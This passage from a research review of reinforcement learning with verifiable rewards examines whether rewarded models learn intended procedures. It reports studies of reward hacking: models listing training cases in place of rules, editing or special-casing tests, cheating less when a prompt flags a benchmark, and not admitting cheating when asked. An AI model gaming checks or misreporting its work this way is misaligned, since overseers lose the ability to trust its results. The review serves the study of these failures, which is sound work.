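| Prefix | max(0, m/L − 0.1 × 1(s is missing or has the wrong length)) | both |
| Sorting match | 1(q = Q) | scheduling |

In the prefix reward, L is the length of S, and m is the number of entries in s that match S before the first mismatch. If the canonical schedule is 5, 2, 4, then "5, 2, 3" earns 0.67 and "5, 2" earns 0.57. The answer "1, 2, 4" earns nothing because its first entry is wrong, even though the other two match. In the sorting-match reward, Q is the list of all activities sorted by finish time, and q is the sorted list that a program extracts from the model's working.

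Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 responses to each test problem and computed two scores. Pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one response is correct, and self-consistency is the share for which the most common answer is correct. Pass@256 is almost useless for the count, which can't be above 16, because 256 tries at such a small whole number will nearly always include the right one. Even the untrained model scored close to 100%.

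### Scheduling: better counts and better schedules

| Scheduling measure | Base model | Answer only | Exact sequence | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common count is right | 24% | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Most common schedule is right | 0.4% | 34% | 72% | 71% |
| Full list sorted correctly | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Longest correctly sorted block, share of list | 24% | 29% | 52% | 44% |

The answer-only reward doesn't depend on which activities the model picks, yet it raised the share of problems with a correct majority schedule from 0.4% to 34% and pass@256 for schedules from 14% to 64%. Rewarding the count evidently reinforced at least some of the work of finding a valid schedule.

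Rewarding the correct count didn't reinforce the whole procedure. The majority count was right twice as often as the majority schedule. Part of this gap comes from the voting, because different wrong schedules of the right size all add votes to the same count. But each of those wrong schedules also earned the reward. Rewarding the schedule instead of the count almost closed the gap.

The paper's pass@256 of about 60% for schedules after training on sequences is inconsistent with its other figures. The most common schedule is right on 72% of problems, and pass@256 can't be lower than that, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

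### Does bad sorting mean the model isn't using the algorithm?

After training on sequences, the model gets most schedules right but almost never produces a correctly sorted list. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorted list is a superficial preface that doesn't determine the schedule. They may be right, but the sorting measure is too strict to settle the question.

To find the sorted list, their program looks for a paragraph containing a word such as "sorted". It cuts the paragraph at the first word suggesting that the model has moved on from sorting, such as "select", "greedy", "so" or "next". The sort counts as failed unless the remaining text contains every activity's number exactly once. A response that began "To select the activities, sort them by end time: 5, 1, 2, 3, 4" would fail, because the program would discard everything from "select" onwards. A blank line between "sorted by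 end time" and the list would also cause a failure.

Alam and Rastogi report that extraction succeeded on over 84% of the trained models' responses, against 40% for the base model. Their appendix defines success as finding a complete list. If the 84% uses that definition, at most about 18% of responses could contain a correct sort (the 2% counted as correct plus the roughly 16% where extraction failed). That would still be far below the share of correct schedules. If the 84% also includes partial lists, the share of responses with a correct sort could be much higher.

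A badly sorted list can also produce the right schedule. In the five-activity problem from the start of this report, the correct order is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose a model writes 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 and then applies the rest of the algorithm. It takes 5 and 2, skips 1, takes 4 and skips 3, which gives the optimal schedule. The list scores zero for exact sorting, and its longest correctly sorted block is a single activity, or 20% of the list. For the models trained on sequences, the longest block averaged 44% to 52% of the list, so they sorted much of it correctly.

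The results therefore fit either a model that sorts roughly and then selects carefully, or one that writes a list but finds the schedule without using the list. Changing the list partway through a response and checking whether the schedule changes would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### What happened when only sorting earned a reward

When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only sorting, the first step of the intended algorithm, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both counts and schedules. In this extreme case, the model learned only the rewarded step, and it output the sorted activities without removing the ones that overlap.

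Combining the sorting reward with the answer and sequence rewards restored performance to the level of the sequence reward, but no higher. Training on sorting first and switching to the answer-only reward later hurt performance. The longer the sorting stage lasted, the harder it was for the model to recover, and after a long enough stage it failed to learn even the training problems. This is probably because a model that outputs a full sorted list every time gets the count wrong in all eight rollouts, and such a group provides no training signal for GRPO.

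Starting with an easier reward isn't always harmful. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems that the base model never solved in any sampled attempt. Training began with dense rewards, which give credit for partial success, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards, and the model went suddenly from failure to mastery. What it learned carried over well to harder versions and new combinations of the same skills, but not to problems that needed a different kind of solution. Unlike ordinary partial credit, the sorting reward could give a response the maximum score without any progress on choosing activities.

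### Subsequences: consistent answers without the working

On subsequences, within a few updates on the answer-only reward, the model stopped writing a chain of thought and gave little more than its final answer. The most common length among its responses was right more often than the base model's. Its pass@k was almost the same as its self-consistency at every number of samples, so nearly all 256 responses to a problem gave the same length. But it was worse than the base model at naming the rows.

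Alam and Rastogi then added the small format bonus to keep the model from dropping its reasoning. Responses stayed about as long as before training, but accuracy ended up similar to that of the model with the short replies. Nearly all of the responses contained Python code, up from 35% for the base model, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

The task-advantage ratio suggests why the working disappeared. If the base model's working on these problems was mostly wrong, skipping it would have reduced the reward very little. The length limit may have contributed too, since a response that ran past 2,048 tokens before reaching its answer received no reward, which would favour short replies. Alam and Rastogi raised the limit to 7,680 tokens for the run with the format bonus, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

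The model was capable of better results. The share of problems on which its most common list of rows was right rose from about 8% to 42% with the exact-sequence reward and to 40% with the prefix reward. The share on which its most common length was right rose from 58% to 63% and 70%, respectively.

Alam and Rastogi repeated the answer-only experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. It was more accurate overall than Qwen on both tasks, but its base and trained versions differed in much the same way. So the results aren't specific to Qwen, though both models are small by current standards.

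### Was the model using a rule of thumb?

Alam and Rastogi attribute the gains on subsequences to superficial heuristics. The poor lists of rows don't prove this by themselves, because one can find the length of the longest increasing subsequence without finding its rows. For the list 3, 5, 1, patience sorting ends with the tails 1 and 5. The number of tails gives the right length, 2, but "1, 5" isn't a subsequence because the 1 comes after the 5 in the list. Recovering the rows takes extra bookkeeping, so a model could in principle run the main part of the algorithm internally and still name the wrong rows.

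To look for the rule more directly, Alam and Rastogi used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the model's numerical answer from features of the list, such as its length, its spread and how often a value exceeds the one before. If these crude features predict the answers well, the model may be relying on a similarly crude rule.

The difficulty is that some of the features come close to giving away the correct answer. Alam and Rastogi excluded the number of tails from patience sorting, because it equals the answer. But they included the tails' mean, standard deviation and slope (the average rise from one tail to the next). For evenly spaced tails, these are enough to recover the number:

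number of tails = √(1 + 12 × (standard deviation / slope)²)

For the tails 335, 452 and 606, the standard deviation is about 111 and the slope is 135.5. The formula gives 3.01, and the true number is 3. Real tails aren't always so evenly spaced, and a random forest wouldn't use this formula, but it could learn roughly the same relationship. The features also include the results of searches that keep only two or three candidate subsequences at a time. On lists of at most 16 numbers, these searches will often find the true length.

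A model that ran the full algorithm perfectly would therefore also give answers that these features predict well, so a good fit can't show that the model used a heuristic. A more informative test would use only lists where a specific heuristic and the algorithm give different lengths, and check which one the model matches.

The error rate is better evidence. The model trained on answers alone gave the wrong majority length on more than a third of the test problems, so it wasn't reliably carrying out a correct algorithm. It's unclear whether it was using a rule of thumb or a faulty version of the algorithm.

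### The same reward can remove or improve the working

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* reports both outcomes within a single task. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes to compute probabilities in networks of ten yes-or-no variables. Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and we want the probability of C. We can calculate the probability of B from that of A, then the probability of C from that of B. Alternatively, we can list every combination of A and B and add up the results. With ten variables, there can be 512 combinations to list, so the step-by-step method is much more efficient.

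Before training, models of all sizes tried to work through the calculation. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model gave its answer directly, much like Alam and Rastogi's model on subsequences. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models still showed their working, used the step-by-step method more often and made fewer errors in deriving the probabilities. The two smaller models had the same reward and the same number of training steps, so the difference between them probably comes from what each could do before training. The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely completed the calculation correctly, so attempting it would have earned little extra reward.

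Lu and colleagues used another language model to classify the methods in 80 responses for each type of question, so the proportions are approximate. But the pattern is consistent with the task-advantage ratio.

### Mazes, where a program can check every step

Alam and Rastogi's text patterns and Lu and colleagues' AI judge can both produce errors. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training small transformers from scratch to write their working in a format that a program can check completely. The models were trained to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid and to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. The program replays each step and rejects the record if any step is illegal or if the steps lead to a different path from the one the model gives.

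The base models learned by imitating examples that paired a maze with either its own search record or one from an unrelated maze. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO.

| Type of maze | Search records in the examples | Correct paths, before and after GRPO | Valid records among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | matching | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
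| Cave-like, with loops | matching | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Branching, no loops | unrelated | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Cave-like, with loops | unrelated | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the cave-like mazes, the model found far more correct paths after GRPO, but its records became much less reliable. The share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid record fell from about 46% (56.2% × 81.1%) to about 39%. So the model had moved away from the search procedure, and hadn't just begun solving harder mazes on which its records had always been bad.

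The check is strict. One illegal step among thousands of tokens invalidates a record, so an invalid record could still be mostly right. But that can't explain the results of the models that learned from unrelated records. They never produced a valid record, yet they matched or beat the models that learned from matching records on the mazes they had trained on. Writing the extra text somehow helped them find paths, but not by carrying out the search it appeared to describe.

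In the chain-following task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, training led the model to traverse the chain directly because wandering increased the risk of a wrong answer. In the mazes, however, an invalid search record evidently did little to prevent the model from writing a correct path.

Moving away from the reference procedure isn't necessarily a failure. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studied CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The base model had learned from records of depth-first search, which follows one line of attempts to its end before going back to try another. After GRPO, the model solved many puzzles with a different number of mistakes than the search it had imitated. This suggests it had found other routes to the solution, and someone who just wants the puzzle solved may not mind which route it takes.

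Even training a network directly on an algorithm's steps may not make it follow them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train a network to reproduce each step of insertion sort. When they decoded its internal state after four steps, as though it had finished, they got a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every one of them, so the network had learned to sort some other way.

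### Procedures that fail on harder problems

A model can also use the intended procedure on familiar problems and abandon it on harder ones. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. In an invented example, the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, then reverses the string. If the output is "31", the model can undo the reversal to get "13" and conclude that the first digit is 1 or 6 and the second is 3 or 8. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is to try 00, 01, 02 and so on, which they call enumeration.

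Here the verifier ran the function on the model's proposed inputs, so it accepted any valid solution. After training, the model used derivation on 85% of problems like those in training but with new functions, and got about 90% right. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the hardest set, where inputs and outputs had different lengths. In most failures, the model kept listing possible digits until it ran out of space.

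The 85% may be too high, because an AI judge sorted the responses and counted anything other than pure enumeration as derivation. The change between familiar and harder problems is still striking. Nothing had gone wrong with the reward, and the base model was clearly able to learn derivation. Checking the trained model's procedure on problems like those in training would have been reassuring.

Adding problems with exactly one solution to the training mix restored much of the derivation and improved accuracy on the harder sets. Training on three one-solution problems for every ordinary one produced the most derivation, but an equal mix gave the best accuracy. With fewer ordinary problems, the model had less practice at finding several solutions and made more errors in carrying out its plan.

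### How common is high reward without the procedure?

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) found that small recurrent networks rarely earned high rewards while learning the wrong thing. These earlier studies might suggest that this happens often, but Allchin's setting was much simpler. The networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, had to steer a machine with a handful of hidden states. In one task, the state was whether the machine had received an even or odd number of 1s. The network chose about half of the symbols, the rest were random, and it earned a reward only if the machine finished in the right state. Allchin then tested whether the machine's state could be determined from the network's internal activity at each step.

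The hardest machines were those in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. One example is the even-or-odd machine, where a network that loses track of the count can't recover by waiting for a symbol that resets it. Among 103 new machines of this kind, the networks failed to learn the state in 86. In most of those cases the reward was also poor, so the networks had failed to learn the task rather than found a successful shortcut.

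Allchin's networks were tiny and wrote no reasoning, so the proportions won't carry over to language models. But the distinction helps in interpreting Alam and Rastogi's results. On subsequences, the model became more consistent but still got more than a third of the problems wrong, so it hadn't found a shortcut that works well, either.

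## Outputs that fit the given examples without containing the rule

In the scheduling and subsequence problems, Alam and Rastogi had to infer the model's procedure from its working. Shortcuts should be harder to hide when the task is to write a rule or a program, because the output is itself a procedure that anyone can read and run. But verifiers usually judge a rule or a program by its results on a finite list of cases, and a model that can see the list can write out the answers to those cases instead of finding the rule.

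### A rule for eastbound trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this shortcut on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives facts about several trains, such as the colours of their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west.

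| | Genuine rule | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Output | `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` |
| In words | A train goes east if it has a red car | train0 goes east, train1 goes west |
| Check on the original puzzle | passes | passes |
| Check after renaming | passes | fails |

In the rule, ":-" means "if", and the capital letters T and C stand for any train and any car.

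The basic verifier applies the output to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, so the rule and the list both pass. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification, because logicians call the set of things that fit a description its extension. Comparing the output with a stored rule wouldn't be enough, because the same rule can be written in many ways, with the conditions in another order or different letters for the variables.

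Isomorphic verification tests the same output on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same features. In the copy, t1 has the red car and goes east, and t2 has the blue car and goes west. The rule still works because it never names a train. The list fails because it covers only train0 and train1, which don't exist in the copy. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one. Both checks need only a single response, not the model's weights or reasoning, so they also work on commercial models.

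Renaming the trains doesn't catch every list, though. A model could write a separate condition for each train, such as "a train with a red car and a short car, or a train with three blue cars, or ...", which identifies the trains by their features instead of their names. That output would still work after renaming, although it is hardly more of a rule than a list of names. The counts below may therefore miss some enumeration.

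Some of the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found were plain lists of the eastbound trains. Others were lists written as rules, along the lines of "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car1_1, or ...", where each car belongs to only one train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because it was prompted to give one.

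### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, spread evenly over 20 levels of difficulty, with one attempt at each.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Genuine rules, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% | 7% |
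| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% | 74% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | 0 | 0 | 0–2% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 0 | 0 | 2–7% | 0% |
| Five other OpenAI models | 0 | 0 | 0–14% | 0% |

The paper's text gives totals of 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20. For GPT-5 mini, it gives 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. (Some of these differ by one from the sums of the table's rows.)

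On the five hardest levels, the choice of verifier changes which model looks best. GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of these puzzles, but another 74% of its outputs were lists that pass the extensional check. An extensional verifier would score it at about 77% and GPT-5 at 50%, even though GPT-5 found far more genuine rules.

Lists become more common with difficulty partly because GPT-5 nano fails to find a genuine rule for more of the harder puzzles, which leaves more cases where it could give a list instead. Among the puzzles for which it found no genuine rule, it gave a list for about 57% at levels 6–10, 67% at levels 11–15 and 76% at levels 16–20. These shares still rise, but much more gently than the raw counts of 37, 147 and 184.

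At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini left about 140 of the hardest puzzles unsolved, down from 230 at low effort, but its shortcuts on these puzzles rose from 0 to 59. Writing out a list takes very few tokens, so the extra effort can't have gone into that. Perhaps the model first searches for a rule and writes a list only after a long search fails.

However, models that fail to find a rule don't always give a list instead. GPT-5 found no genuine rule for half of the hardest puzzles, but it gave a list for only one of them.

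### Does RLVR explain the difference between models?

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR, because the eight models they class as not having had this training produced no shortcuts, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the table, while two of the three Olmo models produced none even though they were trained with RLVR. How the OpenAI models were trained is only presumed, as marked in the paper's table.

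Helff and colleagues describe the Ministral 3 models as reasoning models without RLVR, which appears to be wrong. Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes a reasoning variant and an instruct variant of each size. Mistral trained the reasoning variants with GRPO on question-answer pairs in mathematics, code and visual problems, which is the usual setting for RLVR. The instruct variants had no GRPO training, but they aren't reasoning models. If Helff and colleagues tested the reasoning variants, they found three more RLVR-trained models that took no shortcuts. If they tested the instruct variants, any difference between these and the RLVR-trained models might come from reasoning at length rather than from RLVR.

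Response lengths support this second worry. The eight models in the "no RLVR" group took no shortcuts and averaged fewer than 4,000 tokens per puzzle. The same was true of GPT-5 mini at low effort, but it took dozens of shortcuts when it wrote more. Every run that produced shortcuts averaged at least 4,900 tokens. Long reasoning isn't sufficient to produce shortcuts, since the two Olmo 3 models wrote 16,000 tokens or more per puzzle and never answered with a list of names. But the table can't separate the effect of RLVR from that of long reasoning.

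The Ministral models also had trouble with the notation. Only 47% to 61% of their outputs were valid logical rules, and an output with broken syntax can't pass either check. So for some of their zeros, the models could have attempted a list that never ran.

The best comparison in the table is between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which were trained the same way except that Olmo 3.1 had a longer period of RLVR. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000 puzzles, while the share of genuine rules on the harder half stayed the same. This is consistent with longer RLVR making the shortcut more likely, though 13 is a small number.

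### Changing only the verifier

To test the cause directly, Helff and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles in two runs of about 500 steps each, which differed only in the verifier that set the reward. They recorded the scores under both checks in each run.

With the extensional verifier, the extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout, which is why renaming has also been suggested as a remedy.

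This is much better evidence than the comparison between model families, because the starting model, the puzzles and the algorithm were the same. The released Olmo 3 7B, which had ordinary RLVR training, produced no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles, but a model from the same family learned the shortcut when its reward came from these puzzles and a verifier that accepts lists. So RLVR alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shortcut, and the flaw in the verifier matters a great deal.

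The experiment had only one run with each verifier and used a model much smaller than frontier models. It also can't show where GPT-5 nano acquired the shortcut, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training tasks. GPT-5 nano may have been trained with similar verifiers, or carried over a habit from a different kind of task, such as programming.

### Programs that pass the tests

Most verifiers for code are extensional, meaning that they run the program on a set of inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies primes, and the tests use 2, 7 and 9. A function that returns "yes" for 2 and 7 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests without any method for checking whether a number is prime. Programmers call this special-casing, or hard-coding the tests.

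A program can also pass if it is a real attempt at the rule but contains a mistake that the tests happen to miss. A function that returns "yes" for 2 and for every odd number not divisible by 3 would pass the same tests, but it wrongly accepts 25. A model working as an agent with access to the files around its task may also be able to pass by interfering with the tests or looking up the answer.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a programming environment where they could exactly separate tampering from honest success. The model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the solution. In training, it receives a reward for passing the tests and a small reward for format. The researchers separately compute the true reward, which is 1 only if the model's expression solves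 the original puzzle.

Of eight open models trained with RLVR, two (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) learned to tamper. The other six got better at the puzzle, although tampering would have been rewarded just as much. Presumably they tampered too rarely at the start for training to amplify it.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the resistant models a few examples to start from. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept those that passed the tests, as developers often do when preparing training data. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions, or fewer than 200, had passed by tampering. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution.

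After imitating these solutions, the models still almost never tampered. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to tamper within about 100 steps, and both reached rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero with the same training. In a control experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers removed the tampered solutions before the imitation stage, and tampering never became common.

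The same models' behavior also changed on ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, and showed them up to three tests per task. They then measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had hard-coded the expected results, as a share of those solutions.

| Model | Before training | After imitation and RLVR |
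|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, was still at 3% after the imitation stage and rose to 17% after RLVR. None of this training had rewarded hard-coding. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to target the tests rather than one particular trick.

That seems the most likely interpretation, with two reservations. Another language model judged which solutions were hard-coded, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. Also, the hard-coding rate is a share of passing solutions, so it would rise if training made the models worse at solving problems without hard-coding. For that alone to raise the rate from 4% to 41%, the number of passing solutions that weren't hard-coded would have to fall by more than 90%.

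### When the tests are merely incomplete

Tampering is easy to spot, at least for a person who reads the code. Incomplete tests are a more ordinary problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to measure how incomplete tests affect training. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, and the other used only the added tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each setup five times with different random seeds.

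The model collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training with the original tests than with the added tests, but this difference didn't carry over to its performance afterwards. Both versions were scored with the added tests on 292 problems they hadn't trained on. The version trained on the stricter reward was 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Both versions did better than the model before training.

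Part of the extra reward went to incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned the reward but failed the added tests, and judged 47.57% of them to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of roughly 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of faults in the added tests, such as inputs that the problem didn't allow. Counting every failure on the added tests as a wrong program would have doubled the figure.

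The wrong programs looked like honest errors, and Zhang searched for signs of deliberate exploitation but found none. On the problem that produced the most wrong code of one persistent kind, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another. The share of the reward that went to wrong programs didn't grow detectably during training, even in a longer run of 800 steps. Samples taken from the models before any reinforcement learning usually contained the same kinds of wrong output.

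In about 12% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the added tests. GRPO therefore gave all of the positive advantage in those groups to programs that the stricter suite would reject. This is a reason to expect more damage, but Zhang's results suggest that these updates had little overall effect at this scale.

Accepted errors grew in the train puzzles but stayed level here, perhaps because the shortcut in the train puzzles applies more widely. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so rewarding it on one makes the model more likely to do it on the others, whereas a program that mishandles an untested case of one MBPP problem doesn't help with the next one. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the growth of accepted errors also depends on other things, such as how often the model makes them at the start.

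Zhang obtained similar shares of truly wrong programs with two other small models, 45% and 63%. But models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to recognise that a test suite covers few cases. The result is reassuring for short training runs with small models, but it doesn't show the same for frontier models trained for far longer.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In ordinary coding tasks, someone has to inspect each passing program to find out whether it solves the task or only passes the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this inspection by changing the tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, if the task asks for a function that recognises primes, a changed test may require that 7 is not prime. A correct program fails this test. Any program that passes has violated the specification, perhaps by treating 7 as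 a special case, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

The researchers made impossible versions of two existing collections: LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software with many files. GPT-5 was told to stop and report any flawed test. With one test changed per task, it still passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks when contradictory tests were placed side by side, which makes the conflict more obvious. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests.

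The wording of the instructions greatly affected results on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and OpenAI o3's from over 85% to 33%. The high rates under loose wording are hard to interpret because one of the loose prompts told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that followed the tests was obeying half of its instructions, which is a less clear failure than disobeying an explicit instruction to stop.

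Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, whereas Helff and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder puzzles. The two results are compatible. Making a train puzzle harder makes an honest attempt less likely to succeed, but the list stays just as easy to write. An honest attempt at an impossible task always fails, however easy the original task was, so a more difficult codebase mainly makes it harder to find any way of passing.

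ImpossibleBench measures finished models, so it can't show that RLVR caused the behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides more direct evidence. It reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including the sentence "This hack can satisfy the test." Such excerpts show that some models knowingly work towards the tests, but not how often they do this.

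### How common this is in late 2026

Frontier models still do this, though the newest ones from some developers do it much less. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Old benchmarks can exaggerate the problem if models have already seen the tasks or their solutions. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, therefore used unseen software problems in an environment that couldn't leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, and it would resemble the carry-over Khalifa and colleagues observed, but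 tests of finished models can't confirm where the habit came from.

The lowest published rates come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which agents cheated, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

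These rates cover more than special-casing, because the benchmark also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that cross a boundary they should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A low score is therefore good news about a broad range of behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a model would hard-code tests.

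Developers' own figures also show a decline. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For impossible coding problems, *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

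A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. In Gray Swan's results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, built from situations that tempt a model to cheat, but calls the work very tentative.

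The same post gives a reason to be careful with low rates. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. If a model can often recognise a test without being told, its score will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with a known scoring flaw and no such sentence in the prompt. The model tailored much of its solution to the specific cases used for scoring.

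## Whether right answers in mathematics come with right reasoning

A hard-coded test or a list of trains is visible in the output, but the final answer to a mathematics problem is usually a single number or expression. The working behind it is free text, which a simple program can't check. Researchers disagree about what answer-matching rewards teach in mathematics.

### Why rewarding answers could favour sound reasoning

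Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for right answers also favours right reasoning. Their main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to end in the right answer. Write α for the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning and β for the chance after flawed reasoning. If α is greater than β, correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. (The proof also needs large groups that contain both right and wrong answers.)

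Here, α/β is the task-advantage ratio for the step "reasons correctly". Suppose 20% of a model's rollouts reason correctly, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. More than half of the rewarded rollouts (24 of every 42) then contain flawed reasoning, but the ratio is 3, so training still reinforces correct reasoning.

Because the theorem treats all flawed reasoning as one category, the Logic Prior can hold early in training and fail later. Suppose that another 20% of rollouts skip the derivation and write down an answer the model remembers, which is right 95% of the time. The other 60% are muddled and are right 10% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) β is then about 0.31, so the Logic Prior still holds. But remembering and reasoning both earn more than the average of 0.43, so training reinforces both. Once the muddled rollouts have disappeared, remembering is the only flawed route left, so β rises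 to 0.95, the Logic Prior fails, and training favours remembering over reasoning.

Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a base model's biases happen to lead to right answers. They suspect this is why R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages.

### Counting only the answers with sound reasoning

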